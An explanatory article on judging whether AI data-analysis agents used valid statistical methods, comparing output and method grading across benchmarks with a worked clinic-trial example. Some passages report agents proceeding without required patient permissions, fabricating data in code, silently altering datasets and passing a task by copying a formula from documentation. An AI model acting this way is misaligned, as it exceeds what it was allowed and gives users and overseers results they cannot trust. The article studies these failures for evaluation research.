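# Assessing whether an AI agent's analysis used valid methods

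## What makes an analysis valid, and what a correct answer leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running code and using other tools, and choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Agents now do much of a data analyst's work. Given a question and a set of files, an agent will clean the data, choose a statistical method, run it and write up a conclusion. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this work as a chain of actions and observations that ends in a product such as a report, a cleaned dataset or a trained model. The transcript is the full record of that chain, including its messages, code, tool calls and intermediate results.

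There are two broad ways to assess an agent's work. Output grading scores only the final answer or file, usually against a reference answer. Method grading scores whether the agent's steps support its conclusion. The verdicts can differ because statistical software will run a test even if it is badly chosen. Zhou and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for cases where the agent finishes without an error message but its plausible number rests on a false assumption.

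### What validity means

A method is valid when it supports the stated claim, given the data and the question. The same calculation can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. For example, comparing the average blood pressure of people who do and don't take a drug can support the claim that the averages differ, but not, on its own, the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Statisticians call the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate the estimand, and an analysis can go wrong by estimating one estimand correctly and then drawing a conclusion about another.

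Methods also have prerequisites. Written standards in industrial quality control list these. For example, an engineer should not analyse the variation in a product until the measuring gauge has proved repeatable, because otherwise the variation may come from the gauge. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns such rules into 97 tasks, with matched datasets that differ in whether a prerequisite holds. Its results, reported in October 2026, cover 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. The agents took the right course 92% of the time when the data allowed the next analysis, but only 19% of the time when the data ruled it out.

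In 174 of the errors, the agent had already reported the correct diagnostic before running the analysis that the diagnostic ruled out, so ignorance of the data does not explain the gap. The instructions did not say that stopping early counted as finishing. When the researchers added this, one model's score rose from 23% to 79%, but the other twelve stayed below 50%. The 19% figure is strict, because running a forbidden calculation counted as an error even if the agent left it out of the report. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that 47% of the decisions that called for restraint ended in a report that acted on invalid evidence (interval 31% to 61%).

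Validity is different from accuracy, which is how close a number is to the truth. Even a valid method can give a wrong answer. For example, a properly built 95% confidence interval excludes the true value about one time in twenty. An invalid method can also give a correct answer, by luck or because two errors cancel.

An analysis is reproducible if a second person who runs the same code on the same data gets the same numbers, and a bad analysis can pass that test every time. Instability across an agent's own runs is still a warning sign, although an agent that makes the same choices every time can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 50 business questions to an internal agent at a large online marketplace, three times each. The more capable of two anonymized model configurations changed which tables it used or how it interpreted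 the query on 41 of the 50.

A result is plausible if it looks right to someone who does not check it. One of the marketplace questions was about how first-quarter revenue changed from one year to the next. In a representative run, the headline figures came within about 0.3% of the reference answer and the monthly trends were close. But the agent had used a different table from the prescribed one, and had skipped the breakdown into number of projects and revenue per project that the company's experts expected. Across 30 finance runs, Kolli and colleagues found a non-standard source table in 15 and a missing breakdown in 27. How much this matters depends on the claim. A substitute table that agrees to within 0.3% may be good enough if the agent says only that revenue rose by a certain percentage, but the total provides almost no support for a claim about why revenue rose.

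### A worked example: twenty clinics

Suppose researchers test a programme to help people stop smoking. They randomly choose ten clinics to offer it, while ten others continue as usual, and follow 50 patients at each clinic. After six months, 14% of patients at the programme clinics have stopped smoking, compared with 9% at the others. An agent compares the 500 patients at the programme clinics with the 500 at the others. It reports a difference of 0.05 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of 0.02. The ratio of the two, z, is 2.5. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the programme did nothing, is 0.012. The agent concludes that the programme works.

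But the researchers randomized clinics, not patients. Cochrane's *Including variants on randomized trials* (2024), a chapter in a standard handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, calls such trials cluster-randomized and treats the group as the unit of allocation. Patients at one clinic share doctors and a neighbourhood, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and each additional patient adds less information than a patient from a new clinic would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that lies between clinics. It is 0 when the outcomes of patients at the same clinic are statistically independent and 1 when their outcomes are identical.

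Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual correction, the design effect, for clusters of n people each:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

If ρ is only 0.05, then with 50 patients per clinic the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the variance of the estimate is 3.45 times what the agent assumed. The standard error grows by the square root of 3.45, from 0.02 to about 0.037, which gives z = 1.35 and p = 0.18. The 95% confidence interval widens from (0.01, 0.09) to (−0.02, 0.12), and the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 individually randomized patients would. A stricter analysis would also account for having only 20 clinics, which raises p to just under 0.20.

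Because the clinics are the same size, the difference between the two arms is 0.05 whether one averages over patients or over clinics, so the agent's estimate will pass a check against a reference value of 0.05. But the data don't support the agent's conclusion, because they are quite compatible with a programme that has no effect. An agent that routinely analysed trials this way would report non-existent effects far more often than one time in twenty.

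For decades, human researchers made the same mistake of ignoring clustering in their analyses. *Cluster randomised trials in the medical literature* (Bland, 2004) quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who called this "an exercise in self-deception" in 1978. Bland also cites a review that found only 59% of 152 primary care trials had allowed for clustering. In Bland's own search of the *British Medical Journal*, three of the four cluster trials from 1993 ignored it, and none of the nine from 2003 did.

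Some trials still allocate people in groups but leave the groups out of the analysis. Webster, Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis render interpretations … unreliable*, examined a trial of heat-safety training that allocated farmworkers by work crew, with six crews in total. At their request, the original researchers reran a key table with crews in the model, and two of three statistically significant effects were no longer significant. Webster and colleagues could not find out whether the rerun had also accounted for the small number of crews.

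### Four combinations of answer and method

Right and wrong answers can each come from valid and invalid methods. The clinic trial can illustrate all four combinations, if the reference answer is a difference of 0.05:

| | Valid method | Invalid method |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Reports 0.05 with a standard error of 0.037, and draws no firm conclusion | Reports 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, and concludes that the programme works |
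| Wrong answer | Reports 0.03, having excluded some patients for a stated and defensible reason | Reports 0.08, having dropped the programme clinics with the worst results |

A grader that checks only the estimate accepts the top row and rejects the bottom row. It therefore accepts the invalid analysis that gives 0.05 and rejects the valid one that gives 0.03.

How often a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning varies a great deal with the kind of task. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labelled the answer and the reasoning separately. Both were right in 130 solutions, and the answer was wrong in 83. The remaining 24 reached the right answer with an error in the working, but most of these errors were in an approach the model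 later abandoned or repaired, in a side remark, or in arithmetic that could not change the result. Only two solutions had a gap in the argument that the answer depended on. One of them concerned the effect of a mute on a violin. The question was about a resonance frequency, which does go down, but the model reached that answer by arguing that an amplitude falls.

So a correct answer to a closed problem of this kind is good evidence of sound reasoning. None of the 237 solutions combined clean reasoning with a wrong answer, but the researchers had first screened the questions. Of the 99 they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer, such as one about metal fatigue where the reference assumed a limit of 10⁷ cycles and 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A model that chose 10⁶ would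 have been marked wrong despite sound reasoning. In data analysis, chance and defensible choices both affect the result, so clean reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer however carefully the questions are screened.

Agents reach correct outcomes by invalid routes much more often when they have to act under rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026) covers agents that act on behalf of patients. In 921 of 1,974 runs the agent reached every required outcome, but in 254 of those 921 it broke at least one procedural rule, most often by proceeding without a permission it needed. This share rose from 11% in the easiest settings to 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks but broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These percentages do not carry over to data analysis, since failing to get a patient's consent is not a statistical error. *LLM-Based Data Science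 Agents* (2025), another survey, lists the closest equivalents in data analysis, in which an agent gets a correct final result after adjusting for the wrong variables or silently altering the dataset.

### Graders and their errors

Three kinds of grader can judge an analysis. A programmatic check is a test run by ordinary code, a model judge is a language model that grades another system's work, and a human expert is a person who knows the field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, guidance from January 2026, describes their trade-offs. Code is fast, cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Model judges can grade free-form work, but their verdicts vary from run to run, they have known biases, and they need calibration against human judgments. Experts set the standard for the other two but are slow and expensive. In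 the clinic example, a program that searched the agent's code for a clustered standard error would catch the mistake, but it would also reject an agent that had averaged each clinic's results and compared the averages, which is also a valid method.

A grader makes a false pass when it accepts invalid work and a false fail when it rejects valid work. Its sensitivity is the share of valid work it accepts, and its specificity is the share of invalid work it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and comes to 0.5 for a grader that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. Either rate can mislead by itself. When Yeadon and colleagues had models look for errors in the physics solutions without seeing the reference answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected 97% of the flawed solutions, an excellent specificity, but accepted only 8% of the clean ones. Its balanced accuracy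 was 0.525. (Many researchers, Yeadon and colleagues among them, count a detected flaw as the positive result, which swaps the names sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy stays the same.)

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Two graders who each accept 90% of the work would agree on 82% of it even if they decided at random, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the graders are right, since both can make the same mistake.

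### The case for output grading

Many people who build evaluations prefer not to grade the method. Anthropic reports that the common instinct to check for particular tool calls in a particular order led to tests that were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers had not thought of. Its advice is often to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises developers not to enforce a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks.

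Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) make the argument more general in *Measuring Data Science Automation*. They would rather reward an AI for achieving broad objectives than for following human methods. Electric light automated street lighting by removing the need to climb ladders and light gas lamps, so a test that scored ladder-climbing would have missed the change. Similarly, a language model that can take in a large table directly may not need the charts a human analyst would draw, and an evaluation that requires charts measures resemblance to a human. Output grading is also objective, at least when code does the comparing, because anyone can rerun the check and get the same verdict.

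These are good arguments against prescribing a route but much weaker ones against examining the route the agent took, and the companies do not take them that far. Anthropic suggests grading the transcripts of coding agents as well as running tests on their code, and does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Google's alternative to a fixed sequence is a model judge that assesses whether the steps the agent chose solved the problem successfully and safely. Method grading can give the agent just as much freedom to choose its method. An agent with the clinic data may use a mixed model, generalised estimating equations or simple clinic averages, and all three can support the claim.

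Output grading can also reject good work if the check is faulty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. A researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%.

Output grading works best when the output can be checked directly. Software can be run against a thorough set of tests, a forecast can be compared with data that nobody had when the agent made it, and a company's revenue for a given quarter can be looked up. Someone who needs a forecast can reasonably care more about how accurate it is on new data than about how it was derived. Even in these cases, the check has to measure what the task was for. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*,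 describe a task in which an agent had to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. For one equation, the agent found the exact solution in the accompanying documentation. It submitted that formula without reading the training data and got an error close to zero, although it had learned nothing from the examples.

There is much less to check an open-ended analysis against. There is no record of whether the smoking programme works, and any reference answer is another analyst's result. Zhou and colleagues observe that an analytical task rarely has a single canonical solution, but Testini and colleagues found that evaluations often score agents against one human-produced answer. Most of the evidence a reader has for such a claim is the method used to reach it.

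Fei and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and software, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 research tasks drawn from published papers, 70 of them open-ended. In August 2026 they reported that 77.5% of the 800 runs contained a conclusion that the method did not support, and that 43.8% contained a success for the wrong reason. An agentic judge, a model that can run code and inspect files before giving a verdict, assigned those labels. Its kappa with experts was 0.75 on the 50 runs that experts had also labelled, so the percentages are estimates that include the judge's errors.

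## Benchmarks that compare an agent's methods with expert choices

Experts have already analysed many of the datasets that researchers use to test agents, so a benchmark can grade an agent's method by comparing it with the experts' methods. But several methods can be valid for the same question, as in the clinic trial, so a benchmark will produce false fails if it accepts only one of them and false passes if it accepts anything plausible. Existing benchmarks differ mainly in how closely an agent has to match the experts.

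### A pool of accepted choices

The loosest rule is to collect the choices of many experts and accept a match with any of them. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) does this for 12 research questions, each with a dataset. One question is whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Eleven experienced analysts worked independently and recorded every choice they made. They then reviewed each other's choices and others suggested by GPT-4, and met to settle disagreements. This produced 536 accepted decisions of three kinds: which concepts to include (such as a player's physical size), how to derive them from the data (such as computing body mass index from height and weight), and which statistical model to fit. Even the experts' own choices were open to dispute, with agreement among the analysts at 75% on the derivations and 80% on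 the concepts. For GPT-4's suggestions, agreement was 27% and 13%.

The same choice can be coded in many ways, so comparing the text of two programs would reject valid work. Gu and colleagues instead represented each data transformation as a graph of which columns feed into which. If an agent's code produces a column with the same values as an expert's, the agent gets credit for the steps behind that column, regardless of their order. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether two descriptions of a concept or model meant the same thing. Two of them checked 615 of GPT-4o's outputs and found between 92% and 97% correct, depending on the type.

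In this benchmark, precision measures how much of an agent's analysis matches the pool, and coverage measures how much of the pool the agent reaches in ten runs. The nine language models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed below 35% precision and 13% coverage on statistical models. All nine are long out of date, but the scoring rule's limits apply to any language model. Low coverage doesn't make any one analysis faulty, since a person with a question needs only one sound answer. Low precision is more worrying, but some of the unmatched choices may be sound ones that neither the analysts nor GPT-4 had thought of.

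Comparing choices with a pool also checks each one separately, and two acceptable choices may be incompatible. In the clinic trial, clinic averages and a mixed model of individual patients are both acceptable, but an agent that has averaged the results can't then fit the mixed model, which needs data on each patient. BLADE also does not score the conclusion, so an agent could match the experts on every choice and still misinterpret the result.

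### The research design, field by field

A stricter rule is to fix one reference design and check each part of the agent's design against it. This is easiest for causal questions, where analysts have a small set of standard designs for observational data. An instrumental variable design uses a variable that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that determines who gets the treatment. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

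Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, score the design separately from the numerical estimate. Their 174 questions use 139 datasets and come from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question the agent fills in a form with the design, treatment, outcome, control variables and estimand, plus details such as the instrument or the cutoff. A program compares each field with the reference, and the specification counts as correct only if every field passes. GPT-5.3 did much better on the individual parts than on the whole:

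| What the program checked | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 96.0% |
| Details specific to the design | 90.8% |
| Treatment | 87.4% |
| Type of design | 81.0% |
| Estimand | 74.7% |
| Control variables | 70.7% |
| Every field | 37.9% |
| Estimate inside the reference's 95% confidence interval | 83.3% |

A grader that checked only whether the estimate fell inside the reference interval would pass 145 of the 174 answers, but at least 79 of those 145 had an incorrect specification.

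Some of those specifications had serious faults. In questions about whether gender quotas in parliament change spending on public health, GPT-5.3 used no control variables, although the reference design requires controlling for five country characteristics. Another study estimated how sisters affect a man's attitudes to gender roles, using the sex of his next-younger sibling as an instrument for the share of sisters among his siblings. GPT-5.3 did not identify the instrument and treated the question as an ordinary adjusted comparison.

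Other failures were partly about labels. On the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right design 95.5% of the time but got every field right only 11.4% of the time. In 28 of the 44, it called the estimand a "local average treatment effect" where the reference has "conditional average treatment effect". Econometricians often use the first term for an effect at a cutoff too, so an agent could choose it and still analyse the data correctly. Another 24 failures came from a single group of textbook tasks about home visits to infants, where GPT-5.3 mistook an observational study for a randomized trial, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to separate ones. The 37.9% figure therefore probably understates how often the design was sound.

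The home-visit tasks are among 40 questions where the right design is to adjust for measured differences between the groups being compared. GPT-5.3 identified that design in only 16 of the 40, yet its median error on the estimate was 4%, the lowest for any of the observational designs. At least a few of its estimates were therefore nearly right even though the design was wrong.

Sawarni and colleagues accept any set of control variables that includes the minimum needed to remove bias and excludes variables that would introduce it, such as consequences of the treatment. Each of the other fields has a single correct answer, although the researchers acknowledge that some datasets support more than one defensible design.

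### A hidden method and a reference p-value

Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, judge the method more indirectly, by the p-value it produces. Their benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics course materials. The researchers reran a reference analysis for each task and used its p-value and its decision (whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level) as the answer key. The agent receives a question, a dataset and a description of the data, but isn't told which method to use. Of the tasks, 203 are easy, and the other 222 need a more carefully specified method or contain deliberate data problems such as outliers.

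The looser of the two scores requires only the right decision. The stricter one also requires the agent's p-value, p̂, to be close to the reference value, p\*:

|z(p̂) − z(p\*)| < 0.5, where z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so z(p) is the z-score that corresponds to a two-sided p-value of p. Comparing z-scores makes sense because the step from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 hardly changes the strength of the evidence, while the step from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁰ changes it enormously. These are the average success rates over three runs:

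| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: decision and p-value | Hard: decision | Hard: decision and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

A coin toss would get half of the decisions right, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is not impressive.

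The p-value is only indirect evidence about the method, and it can make a valid method look invalid or an invalid one look valid. It works well in the clinic trial, where the agent that ignored clustering got a z of 2.5 instead of the correct 1.35 and would fail both scores. But suppose patients at the same clinic barely resembled each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The design effect would be 1.245 and the correct z would be 2.24. The agent's z of 2.5 would then lead to the right decision and fall within 0.5 of the reference, so the invalid analysis would pass. Ignoring clustering would do little harm on that dataset, but the same agent would do it again on data where it matters.

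A valid method can also give a result that differs from the reference. Suppose a trial randomizes individual patients and a simple comparison gives z = 3.0. Adjusting for a baseline characteristic that explains 30% of the variation in the outcome is equally valid, and would typically raise z to about 3.6. If the reference analysis did not adjust, an agent that adjusted would fail under the stricter score. Miao and colleagues recognize that several procedures may be defensible for the same task, so they do not reward particular methods in training. They rely instead on inappropriate methods usually producing a p-value some distance from the reference p-value.

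They used this idea to train Fisher-R1, two models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The training set was 8,642 simulated tasks. For each one, a language model wrote a question and a program that generated the data and ran the standard method on it to produce the answer key. They first trained Fisher-R1 to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which Claude inspected the data and checked assumptions before choosing a method. They then used reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a p-value close to the reference and 10% for the right decision.

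On the stricter score, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 41.4% to 64.2% on easy tasks and from 23.7% to 33.0% on hard ones, roughly level with GPT-5.4. Better choice of method accounted for only part of the improvement. For the smaller model, Miao and colleagues classified one run on each of the 425 tasks before and after training. Successes rose from 124 to 212, while operational (non-statistical) failures fell from 185 to 36. Among the runs without an operational failure, the success rate hardly changed, at 52% before and 54% after, though the later group may have included harder tasks. The share of those runs with a wrong choice of method fell from 21% to 7%. After training, only 29 of the 213 remaining failures involved the wrong method, while 49 involved other errors in specifying the statistical model or design, and 65 involved data problems that the agent handled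 badly.

### Data from a known causal model

These benchmarks always use somebody's analysis as the reference, and that analysis may be wrong. Simulated data avoid this problem because the researchers know how they generated them. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) starts each scenario with a graph of causes and effects and a set of equations. A language model writes a story that describes the graph, and a program generates the data. The researchers can then compute the true effect and use standard algorithms to check whether it is identifiable, meaning that, given the graph, unlimited data on the observed variables would be enough to determine it.

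In one scenario, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion, but nobody has measured it. The average effect of irrigation across all farms is not identifiable, so an agent asked to estimate it should decline to give a number. An agent could easily overlook this because the subsidy is an instrument. With some extra assumptions, the agent could use the subsidy to estimate the effect among farmers who irrigate because of it, but that is a different estimand from the average across all farms.

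Leban and colleagues gave twelve models an exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200, three times each. Code does all the grading and scores numerical answers by their distance from the truth. When the effect is not identifiable, the only correct response is to abstain. On tasks that required only the causal graph, the models recovered it exactly from the story in 606 of 612 attempts. They differed much more in how often they recognized that an effect was not identifiable.

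On the 100-task exam, GPT-6 Astra abstained correctly in 95.8% of the cases where it either abstained or should have. GPT-5.5 was next with 72.5%, and Kimi K3 scored 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered every identifiable question with a discrete answer, but it also answered 40% of the questions it should have declined. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.1%. Some models were too cautious on this exam. For example, GPT-5.5 refused to answer a question that had an answer in 16.8% of its decisions, and answered a question that had none in 10.5%.

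The models' nominal 95% confidence intervals also contained the truth less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the truth but was too narrow to include it. The agent in the clinic trial made the same kind of error. GPT-6 Astra had the best record on abstention but came fourth on the harder exam because its intervals were poor.

When an effect cannot be identified, CausalDS counts any response other than abstaining as a missed abstention. But an analyst can sometimes still give bounds, a range that the effect must lie in, or use indirect measurements of the missing variable, such as proxies for soil permeability, under further assumptions. Both can be honest and useful if the report states the assumptions, yet CausalDS gives a well-argued range the same mark as an unsupported number. Its rates of missed abstention may therefore include some valid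 analyses.

### Expert ratings of each decision

Researchers can ask experts to judge each decision an agent made, instead of writing a rule that anticipates every valid choice. Zhang and Branson (2026) did this for a routine scientific job in *Neurodata Without Boredom*. They asked agents to convert eight published datasets of neural recordings from mice into a common format for training a decoder that predicts the animal's behaviour or task from its neural activity. The agents had the original paper, code and data for each dataset. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each attempted every dataset three times, for 48 runs.

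Zhang and Branson wrote their own reference conversion of each dataset and first graded the outcomes. They checked the format, compared statistics such as the numbers of trials and neurons with those in the reference, and tested whether the decoder performed as well as it did with the reference. All 48 runs produced a dataset that could train the decoder, but only 11 passed every check.

These outcome checks accepted some flawed work and rejected some acceptable work. In one run, Claude Code divided time into bins so coarse that they removed much of the neural activity's variation over time. This made the problem easier, so the decoder scored higher than the reference. On all three runs of one dataset, Codex recorded an input variable in seconds while the reference used minutes, so the values did not match, even though the prompt had not specified the unit and the choice had no effect on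 the decoder.

For the method grading, two human evaluators independently rated 1,236 decisions on a five-point scale: incorrect, concerning, ok, match, and better (an improvement on the reference). The first evaluator rated 159 of them (13%) incorrect or concerning. Each dataset required about 26 decisions, so if errors were independent, an agent that got each decision right 87% of the time would get all 26 right in only about 3% of runs. Most errors were mistakes in scientific interpretation, such as excluding the wrong trials or guessing the meaning of a variable from its name. The same agent's grades also varied between runs, and on about 5% of the subtasks they spanned three steps of the scale, for example from "match" to "incorrect".

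The two evaluators agreed on whether a decision was acceptable 90% of the time. Because most decisions were acceptable, this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.55. Zhang and Branson then had Claude and Codex rate the same decisions, with and without the reference solutions. This table takes the first evaluator's ratings as the truth:

| Rater | Acceptable decisions accepted | Faulty decisions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
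|---|---|---|---|
| Second human evaluator | 95% | 60% | 0.77 |
| Claude, with reference | 80% | 72% | 0.76 |
| Codex, with reference | 69% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Claude, without reference | 92% | 28% | 0.60 |
| Codex, without reference | 78% | 56% | 0.67 |

With a reference solution, the model judges matched the second human on balanced accuracy, but they caught more of the faults and raised many more false alarms. The first evaluator agreed with 62% of the second human's flags, 34% of Claude's and 29% of Codex's. The model judges often rejected decisions because of superficial differences from the reference. A reference solution helps a judge find errors, but it can also lead the judge to treat one acceptable method as the only one.

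Zhang and Branson used the judges with references to score newer agents. The best combination, Opus 5 with a revised prompt, averaged 91% but still made errors that spoiled some runs.

### Open-ended reports

A full modelling report contains too many connected choices for a simple comparison with a reference. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 tasks that require such a report, taken from mathematical modelling and applied statistics competitions, and 404 closed questions with known answers. GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% on the closed questions, the highest of the models tested.

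For the open tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared two agent systems, MathModelAgent and LLM-MM-Agent, both running on DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 3 Pro graded each report without a reference report, using seven criteria such as the rigour of the modelling, the use of real data and the treatment of bias. MathModelAgent averaged 61.86 out of 100 and LLM-MM-Agent averaged 54.29. Human raters' scores had similar averages, 61.17 and 52.62.

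The averages are a weak measure of validity because they weight a report's structure and originality as heavily as its methods. MathModelAgent scored 71.5 for structure, partly because it used a fixed template, while LLM-MM-Agent scored 34. But LLM-MM-Agent scored higher for modelling rigour, with 59 against 52.5.

Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual reports. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, averaged 0.41 for one system's reports and 0.51 for the other's. Averaged across the two systems, it was highest for the rigour of the modelling (0.70 and 0.65) and lowest for originality. The 0.51 is probably a little high, because Zhu and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 and Grok-4 for agreeing best with the human raters, and they report the agreement from that same comparison.

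### How benchmarks handle several acceptable methods

A pool of accepted choices works only if experts can list those choices in advance. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, make this criticism of BLADE. Their own tasks come from research on fruit flies and include tracking the flies in video, where nobody could list every algorithm that might work. They leave the method open and check whether the result is about as good as a scientist's. Where correct labels exist, the agent passes most of these tasks if

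score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist)

The tolerance, ε, differs between tasks, and the researchers set it in consultation with scientists in the field. Where no labels exist, the agent's outputs must lie within ε of the scientist's. Agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed nearly every attempt at computing features of the flies' behaviour, but none passed the tracking task. Grading outputs with a tolerance, as the researchers do here, suits tracking because a scientist needs only accurate positions.

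Benchmark designers can also narrow the question until fewer methods are valid. But Horstmann and colleagues found that when their prompts described the scientist's own algorithm, the agent only had to implement it, so the task no longer tested its judgement. When the prompts were too vague, agents produced solutions that differed from the reference for arguably valid reasons. The researchers revised the prompts and checks several times, and in the process found bugs in the scientists' reference code that peer review had missed.

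Horstmann and colleagues also suggest, but did not try, setting the tolerance by measuring how much two experts differ on the same task. P-Bench's designers could do something similar by running several valid analyses of each dataset and accepting p-values in the range they produce, instead of allowing a difference of 0.5 on every task. This would work for the clinic trial, where the valid analyses in the worked example give p-values between 0.18 and 0.20 and the invalid one gives 0.012. But if valid analyses of a dataset give widely different p-values, many invalid analyses would also fall within the range, and a grader would have to examine the method itself.

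## Checks that run code on the agent's analysis

Code can test a method even when there is no reference answer. A program can search an agent's plan and scripts for steps that should or shouldn't be there. It can compare the agent's result with the result a second system gets from the agent's written description. It can also count how often the agent reports an effect in data that contain none, and measure how the agent's answers change when a tester swaps one piece of information for another. Most of these checks use language models for some steps, but the verdict depends largely on comparing numbers.

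### Rules about plans, code and results

Checks that apply fixed rules need the least computation. In a prediction task, a program can log which rows the agent used to fit its model and fail the run if any came from the test set, which would be data leakage (the use of information that should have stayed out of the analysis). A program can also check the agent's plan against the dataset's metadata before the analysis starts, and reject the plan if it depends on a column that doesn't exist.

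*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a team of agents that tests hypotheses about medical scans, with rule-based checks between the stages. The agents write their plan in a fixed format that names the patient groups, the measurements and the statistical test. A deterministic validator (ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same plan) checks that every required field is present and that the groups and measurements exist in the dataset. After the analysis, other rules check that the p-value lies between 0 and 1, that the confidence interval contains the estimate, and that the sign of the effect matches the difference in means. A scan also checks the code for invented data.

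Another rule converts the statistics into one of four labels. It uses the study's power, which here is the probability of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

- Supported: p is below 0.05 and the effect is in the predicted direction.
- Refuted: p is below 0.05 in the opposite direction, or p is at least 0.05 and power is at least 80%.
- Underpowered: p is at least 0.05 and power is below 80%.
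- Invalid: the data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed.

This prevents an agent from treating a small study's failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none. But the rule can work as designed and still give the wrong label if the numbers it uses are wrong. Suppose the smallest difference that would matter in the clinic trial is 0.05. With the correct standard error of 0.037, p is 0.18 and power is about 27%, so the label is "underpowered". With the agent's standard error of 0.02, p is 0.012 and the label is "supported".

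Stoffl and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 64 hypotheses about heart and brain scans, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and then repeated this with smaller open models. With the smaller models, 8.8% of the 591 runs that reached the statistical stage failed the rules because the code made up data. Checking the statistics also exposed unsupported conclusions. On the five hardest hypotheses, simpler systems built on a single model gave the right verdict up to 92% of the time, but none produced statistics that earned the right label. Some of those failures may reflect incomplete output rather than a bad method.

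The rules can reject valid code and let wrong conclusions through, and both happened with the hypothesis that brain tumours without an IDH mutation have larger contrast-enhancing regions than tumours with one. The reference analysis found a very strong difference, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸, but none of five runs with GPT-5.2 reproduced it. In one, the agent wrote statistically valid code but listed a covariate among the predictors, which did not match the plan. The validator rejected the output, and the run ended after six attempts. In the other four, the agents adjusted for tumour grade, got a p-value of 0.59 and concluded that there was no association, yet these runs completed every stage.

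Adjusting for grade was a mistake because grade is part of the explanation for the difference that the hypothesis was about. Tumours without the mutation are mostly high-grade, and high-grade tumours enhance the most, so the adjustment removed that difference. The adjusted figure might help answer a different question, about tumours of the same grade. The validator therefore made one false fail and four false passes on the same hypothesis.

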